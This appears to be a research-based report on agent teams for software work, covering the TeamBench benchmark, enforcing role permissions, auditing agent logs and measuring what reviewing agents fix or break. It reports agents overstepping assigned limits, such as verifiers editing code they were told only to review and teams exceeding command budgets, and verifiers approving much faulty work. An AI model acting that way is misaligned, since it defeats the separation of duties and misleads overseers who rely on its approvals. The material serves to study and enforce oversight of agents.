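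Yang and Shi tested the 45 percent rule on customer service, with six models and about 7,950 simulated conversations. They registered their plan in advance and let the team write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation needs. Of the 13 combinations of model and task area that passed their technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. The rule predicts that a team will help when the single agent scores below 45 percent, but in the two combinations where it clearly did, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Running out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of the average loss. Without any limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it wrote 5.5 times as many tokens.

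This team is unusually relevant because it separates deciding from doing. Wrongful changes to the database fell from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations per side, too small a drop for Yang and Shi to distinguish from chance. However, the database agent could not refuse an order, and Yang and Shi designed but did not test a version with a checker that could. The planner also lacked tool descriptions, which is a serious confound. In a small trial, a fix raised the share of orders carried out as written from about 25 to 72 percent, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the main experiment. Their result is strong evidence against that particular team and weaker evidence against dividing the work in general.

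In *PACE*, teams trailed baselines given several attempts or a matched budget by 4.2 points on average, and they did worse on average in eight of the nine studies. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports an even larger effect, with coding agents that share the writing losing nearly half their capability when paired. Sharing the writing differs from checking it, since two writers can break each other's code. *TeamBench* also finds that teams with enforced roles rarely beat single agents on average.

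There are exceptions besides financial analysis. *CuriousTogether* (2026) finds that teams achieve more per token than single agents in writing stories and reducing stereotypes, while single agents are more efficient at reasoning. Software changes are probably more like the reasoning tasks, because one wrong line can spoil an otherwise good change.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, try to predict when a team will win. In their model, three things hold teams back: agents fail on the same tasks, messages lose information, and no agent can read more than a limited amount. The first is the easiest to put in numbers. If n agents each make an estimate whose error has variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

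v × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n).

With ρ = 0.6, even a thousand agents can't bring the variance below 60 percent of one agent's, and dividing a fixed budget among them makes each agent worse. Liu and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations, but it is consistent with the concern that copies of one model share blind spots.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a related point, that agents who all have the same information can't gain any more by talking to each other. That suggests giving the reviewer information the writer lacks, such as records of past outages or the firm's security rules. Whether this helps the team's case depends on whether the single agent in the comparison gets the same documents, which it could. The argument for a team is stronger if the firm keeps the documents from the writer for security reasons than if it forgot to include them.

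### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose a single agent and a team have attempted the same tasks. A task that both pass or both fail doesn't show which is better, so McNemar's test (1947) uses only the tasks where their results differ. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version. Let b be the number of tasks that only the single agent passes and c the number that only the team passes. If the two are equally good, each of these b + c tasks is equally likely to have been passed by the single agent or by the team, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

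With b = 9 and c = 3, for example, the team looks worse, but the evidence is weak because 12 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 15 percent of the time. A result usually counts as statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Reaching that threshold requires at least six tasks on which the team and the single agent differ, and with exactly six, all must go the same way (2 × 0.5⁶ = 3.1 percent).

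A firm should work out how many tasks it needs before running any, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends. The answer depends on the loss it wants to detect, d, and the share of tasks whose outcome changes, p. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) traces the usual formula to Connor (1987). For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real loss, which statisticians call 80 percent power, it is

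n = (1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²))² ÷ d².

Say that adding checking roles changes the outcome of 15 percent of tasks, with 10 percent going from pass to fail and 5 percent from fail to pass. The loss is then 5 points, and

n = (0.759 + 0.323)² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 470 tasks.

The team and the single agent will get different results on about 70 of those tasks, typically split about 47 to 23. Giving each side its own tasks would require far more, roughly 1,370 per side if the success rate falls from 70 to 65 percent.

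The number of tasks needed rises quickly as the loss shrinks. If 15 percent of tasks have a different outcome with the team than with the single agent, detecting a 10-point loss takes about 115 tasks, and detecting a 2-point loss takes about 2,900. A firm would need about 4,600 to confirm a loss of 1.6 points, like that of the centralized team on SWE-bench Verified.

Few published experiments use nearly that many tasks. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on their authority, has 45 paired tasks per comparison and is meant to detect large effects. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), graders accepted 21.4 percent of one agent's reports and 9.5 percent of another's, but the difference on 70 shared tasks was not significant. *DRBENCHER* (2026) has 268 questions, enough to distinguish a result of 20.1 percent from one of 10.6 percent,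 but not from one of 18.4 percent. The table applies the formula to these and other experiments, again assuming that 15 percent of outcomes change.

| Experiment | Paired tasks | Smallest loss detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, each software configuration | 20 | None |
| *SudoBench* | 45 | None |
| *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* | 70 | About 13 points |
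| The Claude and Codex review experiment | 116 | About 10 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 250 | About 7 points |
| *DRBENCHER* | 268 | About 7 points |
| All of SWE-bench Verified | 500 | About 5 points |

"None" means that even if every changed outcome were a loss, the test would miss it too often. With 20 tasks, only about three outcomes change, and if gains and losses were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The formula is approximate for small samples, and an experiment in which more outcomes change can detect larger losses. Pooling models also helps, so the overall trends in Kim and colleagues' data deserve more trust than any single cell.

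Testing many arrangements at once calls for even stronger evidence, because one of them will often look good or bad by luck. In a pilot with eight SWE-bench tasks, *AgentBetta* (2026) reports a gap of almost 69 points between two single agents. The gap was statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Running each task several times reduces noise but is no substitute for more tasks. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so counting 150 runs of 50 tasks as 150 tasks overstates the evidence. *DRBENCHER* takes the majority result of three runs for each question and then applies McNemar's test. Comparing two identical runs of the single agent also helps, because it shows how many outcomes change by chance. If 12 percent change between those runs and 15 percent change when the team replaces the single agent, most of the 15 percent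 is probably chance.

The checks could still do harm even if the result isn't significant. If 470 tasks show no difference, the 95 percent interval still runs from a loss of about 3.5 points to a gain of about 3.5. A firm that can accept a 3.5-point loss can stop there; otherwise it needs more tasks. At an invented price of $2.71 per task for each side, running all 470 tasks once on both sides costs about $2,550, and three times about $7,600. Finding 470 tasks whose tests the firm trusts is likely to be harder than paying for the runs.

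## Enforcing the roles and checking that they hold

Comparing a team with a single agent measures the cost of separating duties only if the team's duties were actually separate. Many agent teams rely on prompts alone to keep the roles apart. A model usually complies, but its prompt doesn't restrict the harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. If a reviewer agent tries to save a file and the harness allows it, the file changes. Permissions prevent this because the harness or operating system blocks the request, regardless of the prompt or the model's decision.

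Small models often ignore such prompts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, ran 1,200 software requests through ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks that assign job titles by prompt. In ChatDev with a small Qwen model, at least one agent did another role's work in 43 percent of tasks. One reviewer, told to give only comments and suggestions, also wrote a new version of the program. Adding examples of good and bad behavior to the prompts lowered the rate to 26 percent. Having another model judge every response, and regenerating the bad ones, lowered it to 15 percent but made tasks take 35 percent longer. The paper's own method, which adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, lowered the rate to 8 percent and saved time.

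Stronger models also break limits that nothing enforces. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams running on GPT-6 Sol a task with a limit of 20 commands for the whole team. Ordinary teams ran 57 to 72 commands and broke the limit in all five runs. When Heng showed the agents a running total, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but teams still broke the limit in four of the five runs. When the harness refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit, and the teams made about as much progress on the task. Separation of duties is a different kind of rule, but the lesson carries over because agents can know that rule too and still break it.

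Training can also teach agents to use no more authority than a task needs. Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model this way in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, which cut excess use of authority by 7 percentage points in a 400-task study. They recommend such training as an extra layer, not a replacement for permissions.

### How TeamBench separates the roles

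The most direct comparison of prompts and permissions comes from TeamBench, a benchmark that Yubin Kim and colleagues released in May 2026. It has 851 task templates, most based on real bug reports. Each task comes with a full specification, a shorter brief, a workspace containing the code, and a grading script. A Planner reads the specification and sends instructions, an Executor writes the code, and a Verifier decides whether to approve it.

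| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | Read | No access | Read |
| Short brief | Read | Read | No access |
| Code | No access | Read and write | Read |
| Executor's test logs | No access | Read and write | Read |
| Commands | Cannot run | Can run | Cannot run |
| Messages between roles | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
| Final verdict | No access | No access | Write |

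Each role runs in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the folders that role may use. The Executor's container does not include the specification, so no command can open it there. The Verifier's copy of the code is read-only. No single role can read the full requirements, change the code and also certify the result.

Separation of duties does not require hiding the specification from the Executor. The researchers hid it so that the Planner would have something to contribute, but the Executor retained only about a fifth of the specification's critical terms. A firm whose writer sees the full request should lose less information, so these teams may do worse than a real pipeline would.

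To find out what each role adds, the researchers ran five conditions:

- Solo: one agent has the full specification and every tool.
- Restricted: one agent has the tools but only the brief.
- No Plan: the Executor and Verifier work without a Planner.
- No Eval: the Planner and Executor work without a Verifier.
- Full: all three roles take part.

They combine three of these in a Teamwork Necessity Index:

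TNI = (S_team − S_restricted) ÷ max(ε, S_solo − S_restricted),

where each S is a score between 0 and 1 and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The denominator is what the specification is worth to an agent working alone. The numerator is how much the full team gains over an agent that never sees the specification. An index of 1 means that the team matches Solo, and a higher one means that it does better.

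In one task, a program in three languages fails to build because each language expects a different arrangement of files, and only the specification gives the right one. Restricted scored 0.10, Solo 0.45 and the full team 1.00, so

TNI = (1.00 − 0.10) ÷ (0.45 − 0.10) = 2.6.

The researchers report 2.00 for this task, so they may cap the index.

The index means little when Solo scores no higher than Restricted. On the 90-task leaderboard, TeamBench reports that six of 13 models had a higher pass rate in Restricted than in Solo. GPT-5.4 passed 35.6 percent of tasks without the specification and 12.2 percent with it. Hiding the requirements is unlikely to make a model better at meeting them, so something else probably went wrong in the Solo runs. Missing sign-off files may be one cause. Heng found that single agents often never write this file, which the default grader counts as a failure, although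 the leaderboard's scoring rule is meant to avoid that penalty.

### Prompt-only roles against enforced roles

The researchers compared roles set only by prompts with roles enforced by permissions, using 25 tasks, three model families and two versions of each task, for 150 planned runs per condition. Teams with prompt-only roles passed 42.7 percent of runs, and teams with enforced roles passed 40.5 percent. The difference could easily be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.91).

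The Verifiers, though, tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times when only a prompt forbade it and 72 times under enforcement. The number probably fell because a Verifier tends to give up if its first edit fails and carry on if that edit succeeds. Under enforcement the attempts change nothing, but with only a prompt an edit can go through, and the Verifier is then approving its own work.

Enforcement did not make the agents better behaved overall. A fixed set of rules flagged 6.4 percent of turns in an average prompt-only run and 6.2 percent in an average enforced run, and the planned test found no significant difference in compliance (adjusted p = 0.11). Permissions mainly reduced one type of serious violation.

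Similar pass rates also don't prove that enforcement has no effect on success. They suggest that any effect isn't large, but a loss of several points remains possible. According to the formula for paired comparisons in the previous section, 148 pairs are enough to reliably detect a loss of about 9 points if 15 percent of outcomes change. The smallest loss that can be reliably detected is probably larger, because the pairs reuse the same 25 tasks.

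A further condition kept the permissions but gave all three roles the same conversation history. It might have shown whether independent context matters, but some runs were lost, mostly because one provider's usage quota ran out. The pass rate was 48.0 percent among the 102 runs that finished, or 32.7 percent if the missing runs count as failures. The researchers treat the result as inconclusive.

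### What the Verifier adds

A different experiment tested how well the Verifier judges. It took one inexpensive model from each of three providers (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini) and filled the three roles with every combination of them, which made 27 teams. Each team attempted 25 tasks three times. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced both a verdict and a grade.

| | Work passed the grader | Work failed the grader |
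|---|---|---|
| Verifier approved | 285 | 384 |
| Verifier rejected | 20 | 394 |

The false-accept rate was 384 ÷ (384 + 394) = 49.4 percent, ranging from 36 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77 percent for Gemini-3 Flash. The false-reject rate was 20 ÷ (20 + 285) = 6.6 percent.

A manager who sees only the verdicts will find the table's rows more useful than its columns. Before review, 28 percent of submissions were correct. Of those approved, 43 percent were correct, so most approvals were wrong. Rejections were far more reliable, since 95 percent of rejected submissions were faulty. With a stronger writer, a larger share of the same Verifier's approvals would be correct, because it would receive fewer faulty submissions.

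The other 942 runs have no valid verdict because of harness errors, timeouts or Verifiers that never finished. If each of them counts as a rejection of faulty work, the false-accept rate falls to 384 ÷ 1,720 = 22.3 percent. This is the most favorable reasonable estimate of the Verifier's judgment, but nearly half of all runs still ended without an approval or a rejection, and a firm would have to pay to resolve them.

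Some of the disagreement between Verifiers and the grader may come from errors in the grader. The researchers audited the 90 leaderboard tasks, checking among other things that the grader accepts at least one known solution, and 57 tasks passed. On those 57, the false-accept rate was 38.7 percent.

Whether the Verifier improves the finished work is less clear, because four analyses of the benchmark disagree:

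| Analysis | Tasks and models | Measure | Effect of adding a Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ablation | 155 tasks, Gemini-3 Flash | Mean partial score | −5.5 points |
| TeamBench project page | 147 tasks, Gemini-3 Flash | Mean partial score | None |
| Leaderboard, averaged across models | 90 tasks, 13 models | Pass rate | +3.2 points |
| Heng's reanalysis | 28 tasks, 6 models | Pass rate | +11 to 12 points |

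A Verifier could raise the pass rate while lowering the mean partial score. A partial score gives credit for each check that the program passes, while a pass requires all of them. The two measures would therefore move in opposite directions if a Verifier got some nearly finished programs to pass but badly damaged others.

The choice of model matters at least as much. Two models account for the whole gain on the leaderboard. With a Verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 1.1 to 28.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.7 to 27.8, while the other 11 models did 0.6 points worse on average. A model that passes almost nothing without a Verifier probably has trouble finishing or submitting its work, and a Verifier may fix that without judging code well. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for how much a Verifier helps, so a firm would have to run the ablation on its own models to find out.

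A Verifier can make a team's results worse. On one bug in Django, a web framework, the Executor had written a patch that would have raised the score. The Verifier then asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the Executor broke a previously passing test while adding it. The team scored 0.33 without the Verifier and 0.25 with it.

### Hard tasks, easy tasks and mixed teams

In the main ablation, the full team scored only 0.5 points more than Solo on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.20). The team scored 15.7 points more than Solo on the fifth of tasks where Solo did worst, and about 9 points less on the fifth where Solo did best.

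This fits the earlier finding that teams help least where a single agent is already strong, but the sorting exaggerates the pattern. Some tasks land in the bottom fifth because the single agent had an unlucky run, so almost any second attempt would do better, and some land in the top fifth through good luck. Sorting the tasks by one set of Solo runs and comparing the team with another set would avoid this. In the paper's second analysis, of 472 pairs of models and tasks, the team's gain is largest, at 7.6 points, where Solo scores about 0.54, rather than on the hardest tasks.

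The 27 mixed teams give the benchmark's best information on price. TeamBench lists the pass rate, dollars and turns for each team over 75 runs:

| Planner / Executor / Verifier | Pass rate | Total cost | Turns per run | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini / Haiku / Haiku | 26.7% | $20.52 | 54.1 | $1.03 |
| Haiku / Haiku / Haiku | 22.7% | $39.58 | 54.3 | $2.33 |
| GPT / GPT / Haiku | 22.7% | $10.98 | 30.9 | $0.65 |
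| GPT / GPT / GPT | 18.7% | $2.09 | 25.2 | $0.15 |

The team with a Gemini Planner passed three more of its 75 runs than the all-Haiku team, at about half the cost. That four-point gap is too small to show that the Gemini Planner team was better. The team with a Haiku Verifier took six more turns per run than the all-GPT team and cost $8.89 more in total. It also passed three more runs, at about $3 for each extra pass if the gain wasn't luck.

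These results give little support for using different models as Executor and Verifier. In the best mixed team, the two roles use the same model and only the Planner differs. The experiment tried every combination, so it also directly tests whether a Verifier from another provider gives better results. Across all 27 teams, the pass rate was 19.3 percent when one model filled both roles (130 of 675 runs) and 16.6 percent when different models did (224 of 1,350). The difference is small enough to be chance, and pass rates don't directly measure shared blind spots. But if using a second provider to check the work had a large benefit, it should have appeared here.

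None of this compares teams with a single agent given the same amount of computation. According to the project page, a team makes two to three times as many model calls as Solo, and that comparison was still pending.

### People in the same roles

Eighteen people also worked on the benchmark's tasks, in 40 completed sessions. Some worked alone, some acted as the Verifier for an agent Planner and an agent Executor, and some worked in teams of three people under the same permissions.

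| | Alone | One person with agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Median minutes | 11 | 3 | 26 |
| Median actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Sessions ending in approval | Not recorded | 16 | 11 |
| Mean partial score | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

People who worked with agents mostly approved the work quickly. Nine of the 17 sessions took under three minutes, and 16 ended in approval, though only four of the 17 results passed every check. The human teams approved all 11 of their results, none of which passed every check. These pass counts may be too low because one set of tests could not be reproduced exactly for the regrading.

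Three-person teams took a median of 26 minutes, or 78 minutes of human time, about seven times the 11 minutes of a person working alone. The comparison is rough because the groups had different tasks, and the teams' tasks were mostly hard. When team members named what had hurt the outcome, 17 of 32 responses cited time pressure, 14 cited information that another role held, and only four cited a missed fault. Team members rated the Verifier as valuable, at 3.75 out of 5, even though the people in that role sent the fewest messages and approved everything.

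The study is a pilot. More than half of its sessions with agents lasted less than five minutes, and its plan excludes those from comparisons of outcomes. The study is good evidence that people rush such approvals in an experiment, where a bad approval has no consequences for them. Someone responsible for a live payment system might read more carefully.

### What enforcement achieves

Enforcement appears to lower the pass rate only slightly, and unlike a prompt, it ensures that the reviewer cannot change the code it approves. This protects against abuse, which these experiments on ordinary tasks barely measure. For catching errors, enforcement guarantees only that a different agent gives the verdict. A Verifier that approves half of the failing work gives weak assurance, however well the permissions separate it from the writer, and a firm could satisfy the access rules and still release most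 of its faulty changes.

The Verifier's job was unusually hard in this design, however, because it could not run the program or its tests and had to judge from the code and the Executor's own logs. The researchers list other limits: agents had a capped number of turns, worked through files and never discussed the work over several rounds, and the study did not compare larger and smaller models from the same provider. They suggest that checking tools or requiring evidence for approvals could lower the false-accept rate.

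Two experiments give this some support. In Heng's experiment on turning a specification into tests, ordinary teams signed off wrongly in all five runs. When the harness accepted an approval only if a visible check also passed on a rerun, wrong sign-offs fell to two of five. But they also fell, to three of five, when Heng only showed the agents the current state of the work, and with five runs each, all these differences could be due to chance. In a TeamBench experiment with five tasks, specialist tools such as a security scanner raised the team's average score from 44.9 to 60.6 percent. The Planner had the tools, though, so the gain shows only that better information can help a team, and a Verifier might use it less well.

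### Auditing role violations in logs

A pass rate doesn't show whether agents kept to their roles, so a firm has to look at what each agent did. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit to do this and used it on ten pairings of a model with a harness. In every harness, more than half of the agents on an average task committed a violation. Violations include using a tool that the role didn't need, and only 10 of the 210 tasks involve software, so this figure is a poor estimate of how often coding agents do something dangerous. A firm could still adapt the method as follows.

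1. Write each permission as a rule that a program can check, naming the role, the action and the object, such as "the reviewer may not write to the source folder." Mark violations that would defeat the separation of duties as serious and merely unnecessary actions as minor. Keep the audit rules and scoring out of the agents' reach, so that they can't tailor their behavior to them.

2. Record every tool call and message outside the agents' control, in a log that allows additions but no changes. Each entry needs the run, the time, the agent, its role, the full request and the result, including refusals. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, recommends structured handoffs as well, so that an investigator can see who passed on an error.

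3. Take each agent's identity from its account or container, and not from the role label in the chat history. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases where a framework ran correctly but stored the wrong label. In one, AutoGen, a framework for building agent teams, recorded a user agent's messages as the assistant's. An audit that trusted such labels would blame the wrong role.

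4. Compare the log with the rules automatically. Liu and colleagues look for four things: a tool that the role may not use, a permitted tool used on the wrong object, a message to the wrong recipient, and sensitive information in a message. The firm should also compare the files before and after each role's turn, because an agent can change a file with an ordinary shell command and never call the editing tool.

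5. Count blocked attempts separately from successful violations. A blocked attempt suggests a confusing prompt or a badly behaved agent. A successful one means that the permissions have a hole, and every approval since the hole opened needs another look.

6. Check the text of messages too, since a reviewer can paste a rewritten program into a comment without touching a file. *ATC* (2026) describes a checker that screens each message before other agents see it, for example for work that belongs to another role or a kind of statement that the role may not make. If a model does the judging, hide the final grade from it. When three models judged 285 TeamBench runs with the grader's verdict in view, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Without the verdict, it was 0.07. A person should therefore check a sample of the model's judgments.

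7. Plant some violations and confirm that the audit finds them. In an early version of Heng's experiment, the guard made no difference because it was counting entries in a ledger while the teams overspent on shell commands. It's also worth planting legitimate requests, because *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging permissions by false denials and delay as well as by the attacks they stop.

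8. Report the share of runs with at least one violation beside the total number of violations, for each role. The 256 edit attempts by prompt-only Verifiers come to about 1.7 per run, but they could have come from most runs or from a handful. If the audit finds no successful violations in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 percent confidence. A clean record over 300 runs therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1 percent, and only for tasks like the ones in the sample.

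## Measuring what a reviewing agent fixes and breaks

How to measure a reviewing agent's effect depends on whether it can rewrite a change or, like TeamBench's Verifiers, only accept or reject it. A reviewer that rewrites code can fix a fault without sending the change back to the writer, but it can also break working code. A reviewer without that ability can make only two kinds of mistake, which are approving faulty work and rejecting sound work.

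### Reviewers that may rewrite

The experiment by Xiang and colleagues with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 is a clean test of rewriting. The writer received a medium or hard problem from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, and returned a complete Python program. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, and had to return either the original program or a corrected version. The reviewer could not run code or see any tests. In the table, "fixed" counts drafts that failed the hidden tests before review and passed afterward, and "broken" counts the reverse.

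| Writer and reviewer | Pass rate (116 problems) | Fixed | Broken | Cost per problem | Latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude alone | 91.4% | – | – | $0.226 | 86.2 |
| Codex alone | 71.6% | – | – | $0.190 | 38.5 |
| Codex, then Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.443 | 112.4 |
| Codex, then Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.312 | 67.9 |
| Claude, then Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.389 | 135.8 |
| Claude, then Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.382 | 118.0 |

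Both reviewers clearly improved Codex's drafts. Claude's drafts did not improve when Claude reviewed them, and they got worse when Codex did. That decline is only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.046). The difference between the two mixed pairings (89.7 and 82.8 percent) could be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.14).

No reviewed pairing was more accurate than Claude alone, and all four cost more. Even the best-looking review, Claude's review of a Codex draft, is hard to justify on these figures. It added $0.253 to the cost, more than the $0.226 Claude needed to solve a problem from scratch, and the result was slightly less accurate. Claude might have done as well by ignoring the drafts. Codex reviewing itself did finish 18 seconds sooner than Claude alone.

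A firm that must involve a second party can't choose Claude alone. If Claude writes, having another run of Claude review the work costs 72 percent more and takes 58 percent longer than Claude alone on these problems, with no change in the pass rate. Even then, duties aren't fully separated, because nobody approves the reviewer's own edits.

In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang compares the harmful pairing to a junior programmer rewriting a principal engineer's work, and advises always using the more capable model as the reviewer. The experiment supports this only in part, because Codex also improved its own drafts by 12.9 points. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the effect of review also depends on how the writing model works. Claude spent more than twice as long on its drafts and may already have caught most of what a reviewer could find by reading,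 while Codex left more for a reviewer to find.

Xiang and colleagues read some of the edits and found that helpful reviews tended to repair one detail, while harmful ones tended to replace a working design. In one case, Codex replaced a correct method for finding running medians with one that failed. The prompt may have encouraged such rewrites, because it asked the reviewer to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and required a finished program every time, with no separate step for deciding whether to change anything. The count of fixes also includes some minor ones, such as removing formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program.

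Contest problems fit in a single file, unlike most commercial changes, and there is less evidence from larger codebases. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a second pass over patches for SWE-bench Verified, in which the reviewer followed written checking procedures but could not run tests. The second pass produced eight gains and two losses, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In a separate comparison on 44 tasks, the original patches solved 33, as did patches reviewed with the procedures, and patches given an ordinary review solved 32.

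### The break-even point for rewriting

Xiang and colleagues do not calculate when a rewriting reviewer stops being useful, but their counts make it possible. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct. The fix rate, f, is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer repairs, and the break rate, b, is the share of correct drafts that it makes faulty. After review, the share of correct programs is

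p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f.

Review helps if the repairs, (1 − p)f, outnumber the breakages, pb. That is true only while

p < f ÷ (f + b).

| Writer and reviewer | Correct drafts (p) | Fix rate (f) | Break rate (b) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, then Claude | 71.6% | 26/33 = 79% | 5/83 = 6.0% | 93% |
| Codex, then Codex | 71.6% | 21/33 = 64% | 6/83 = 7.2% | 90% |
| Claude, then Claude | 91.4% | 3/10 = 30% | 3/106 = 2.8% | 91% |
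| Claude, then Codex | 91.4% | 3/10 = 30% | 13/106 = 12.3% | 71% |

At the rates at which Codex fixed and broke Claude's drafts, review would help only if fewer than 71 percent of the drafts were correct, but 91.4 percent were. The 71 percent is a rough figure because the fix rate comes from only ten faulty drafts, three of which Codex fixed. The 95 percent interval for that rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, which alone puts the break-even point anywhere from 35 to 84 percent. The whole range is below 91.4 percent, so the conclusion that review doesn't help this pairing holds.

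Fix and break rates describe a reviewer working on a particular writer's drafts, and a firm can't carry them over to another writer. Suppose someone had measured Codex reviewing its own drafts and used those rates to predict how it would do on Claude's:

0.914 × (1 − 0.072) + 0.086 × 0.636 = 0.90.

The prediction was 90 percent and the result was 82.8 percent. The drafts differ in ways that p doesn't capture. Claude's failed drafts are probably for harder problems, which makes them harder to repair. Its correct drafts include solutions to at least 23 problems that Codex had failed alone, so Codex was often judging code for a problem it couldn't solve.

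The condition gets stricter as the writer improves. At p = 95 percent, the fix rate has to be more than 19 times the break rate. If a reviewer broke 2.8 percent of correct programs, as Claude did when reviewing its own drafts, it would have to fix more than half of the faulty ones.

The break-even point also ignores the price of the review. If a review costs c and a faulty program costs the firm V, review pays only while

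p < (f − c ÷ V) ÷ (f + b).

For Claude reviewing Codex, with c = $0.253 and an invented V of $5, the limit falls from 93 to 87 percent.

A firm can measure the two rates by saving every draft before the reviewer sees it and running the same hidden tests on the draft and the final version. The fix rate is harder to measure because only faulty drafts count toward it. If the writer is right 91.4 percent of the time, a firm needs about 580 tasks to collect 50 faulty drafts.

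### Deciding before editing

Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether a draft needs changing before writing anything. Farrag (2026) tested a similar prompt in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*. Six models from six vendors judged whether short Python and Java programs, some correct and some with known bugs, met a written requirement. Under the fullest prompt, models also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix.

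The models rejected 16.0 percent of the correct programs, and 17.5 percent of the edits they proposed for these programs failed the tests or did not run. Multiplying the two gives a break rate of about 2.8 percent, far below the 12.3 percent for Codex on Claude's drafts. The models also rejected 99.2 percent of the buggy programs, and 93.1 percent of their proposed fixes passed the tests, so the fix rate was about 92 percent. The break and fix rates imply a break-even point of 97 percent.

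That is encouraging for deciding first, but it isn't a fair comparison with the contest problems because Farrag's programs were short and most of the bugs were easy to spot. On the strictest tests, only 85.1 percent of the fixes passed. Farrag also eventually found defects in 79 of the programs labeled correct, often because a reviewer had pointed them out. With the labels corrected, the models rejected 5.9 percent of correct programs, and 28.9 percent of their edits to those programs did harm, so they broke about 1.7 percent of correct programs.

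Asking models for a fix as well as a verdict makes them reject more correct programs. With corrected labels, they rejected 3.7 percent of correct programs when asked only for a verdict. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, Farrag estimates that also asking for a fix adds 2.0 false rejections and supplies 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. The extra false rejections seem worth accepting if a team uses the fixes, but not if its pipeline uses only the verdict.

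### Reviewers that may only accept or reject

For an accept-or-reject reviewer, the number that matters most is the share of faulty work among what it approves. Let a be the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate. Then

faulty share of approvals = (1 − p)a ÷ ((1 − p)a + p(1 − r)).

Approved work is better than unreviewed work whenever a is less than 1 − r, which means that the reviewer approves faulty changes less often than sound ones. This holds for any p, so there is no break-even point like the one for rewriting. Better writers instead raise the price of each catch. The number of sound changes rejected for every faulty one caught is

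pr ÷ ((1 − p)(1 − a)),

and it climbs steeply as p approaches 1.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They had ten current models carry out requests in 140 open-source Python projects and collected changes that the models submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests. They paired each faulty change with a correct one by the same model for the same request. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 changes without knowing which model wrote them, for a total of 21,800 reviews. The reviewers could write and run tests.

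Seven of the ten models were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the faulty changes. The three from OpenAI were strict and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. Half the changes were faulty by design, so the next table applies the measured rates to a more typical mix. It assumes 5 percent of changes are faulty, about the average for these models on single requests.

| Reviewer | False accepts (a) | False rejects (r) | Faulty share of approvals | Sound changes rejected per faulty one caught |
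|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Cuadron and Gupta) | 77.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% | 6.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Cuadron and Gupta) | 40.4% | 58.4% | 4.9% | 18.6 |
| Three Claude 5.5 models, all effort settings (Shen and colleagues) | 58.6% | 8.6% | 3.3% | 3.9 |
| Six models, verdict only (Farrag) | 1.0% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 0.7 |

Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten reviewers at telling faulty changes from sound ones, but it would reduce the faulty share of approved changes only from 5 to 4.2 percent. GPT-6 Astra catches more faults but rejects so much sound work that this share hardly falls. A manager who compared reviewers only by the number of faults caught would therefore choose the wrong one.

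These reviewers' results differ from Farrag's largely because the faults were different. Farrag used planted bugs in short functions, while Cuadron and Gupta used mistakes that the writer had missed, and Shen and colleagues used patches that had already passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. A firm whose reviewer works after the tests should expect results closer to theirs, because the tests will have removed the easy faults. TeamBench's Verifiers, which approved about half of the failing work, also fall between the extremes.

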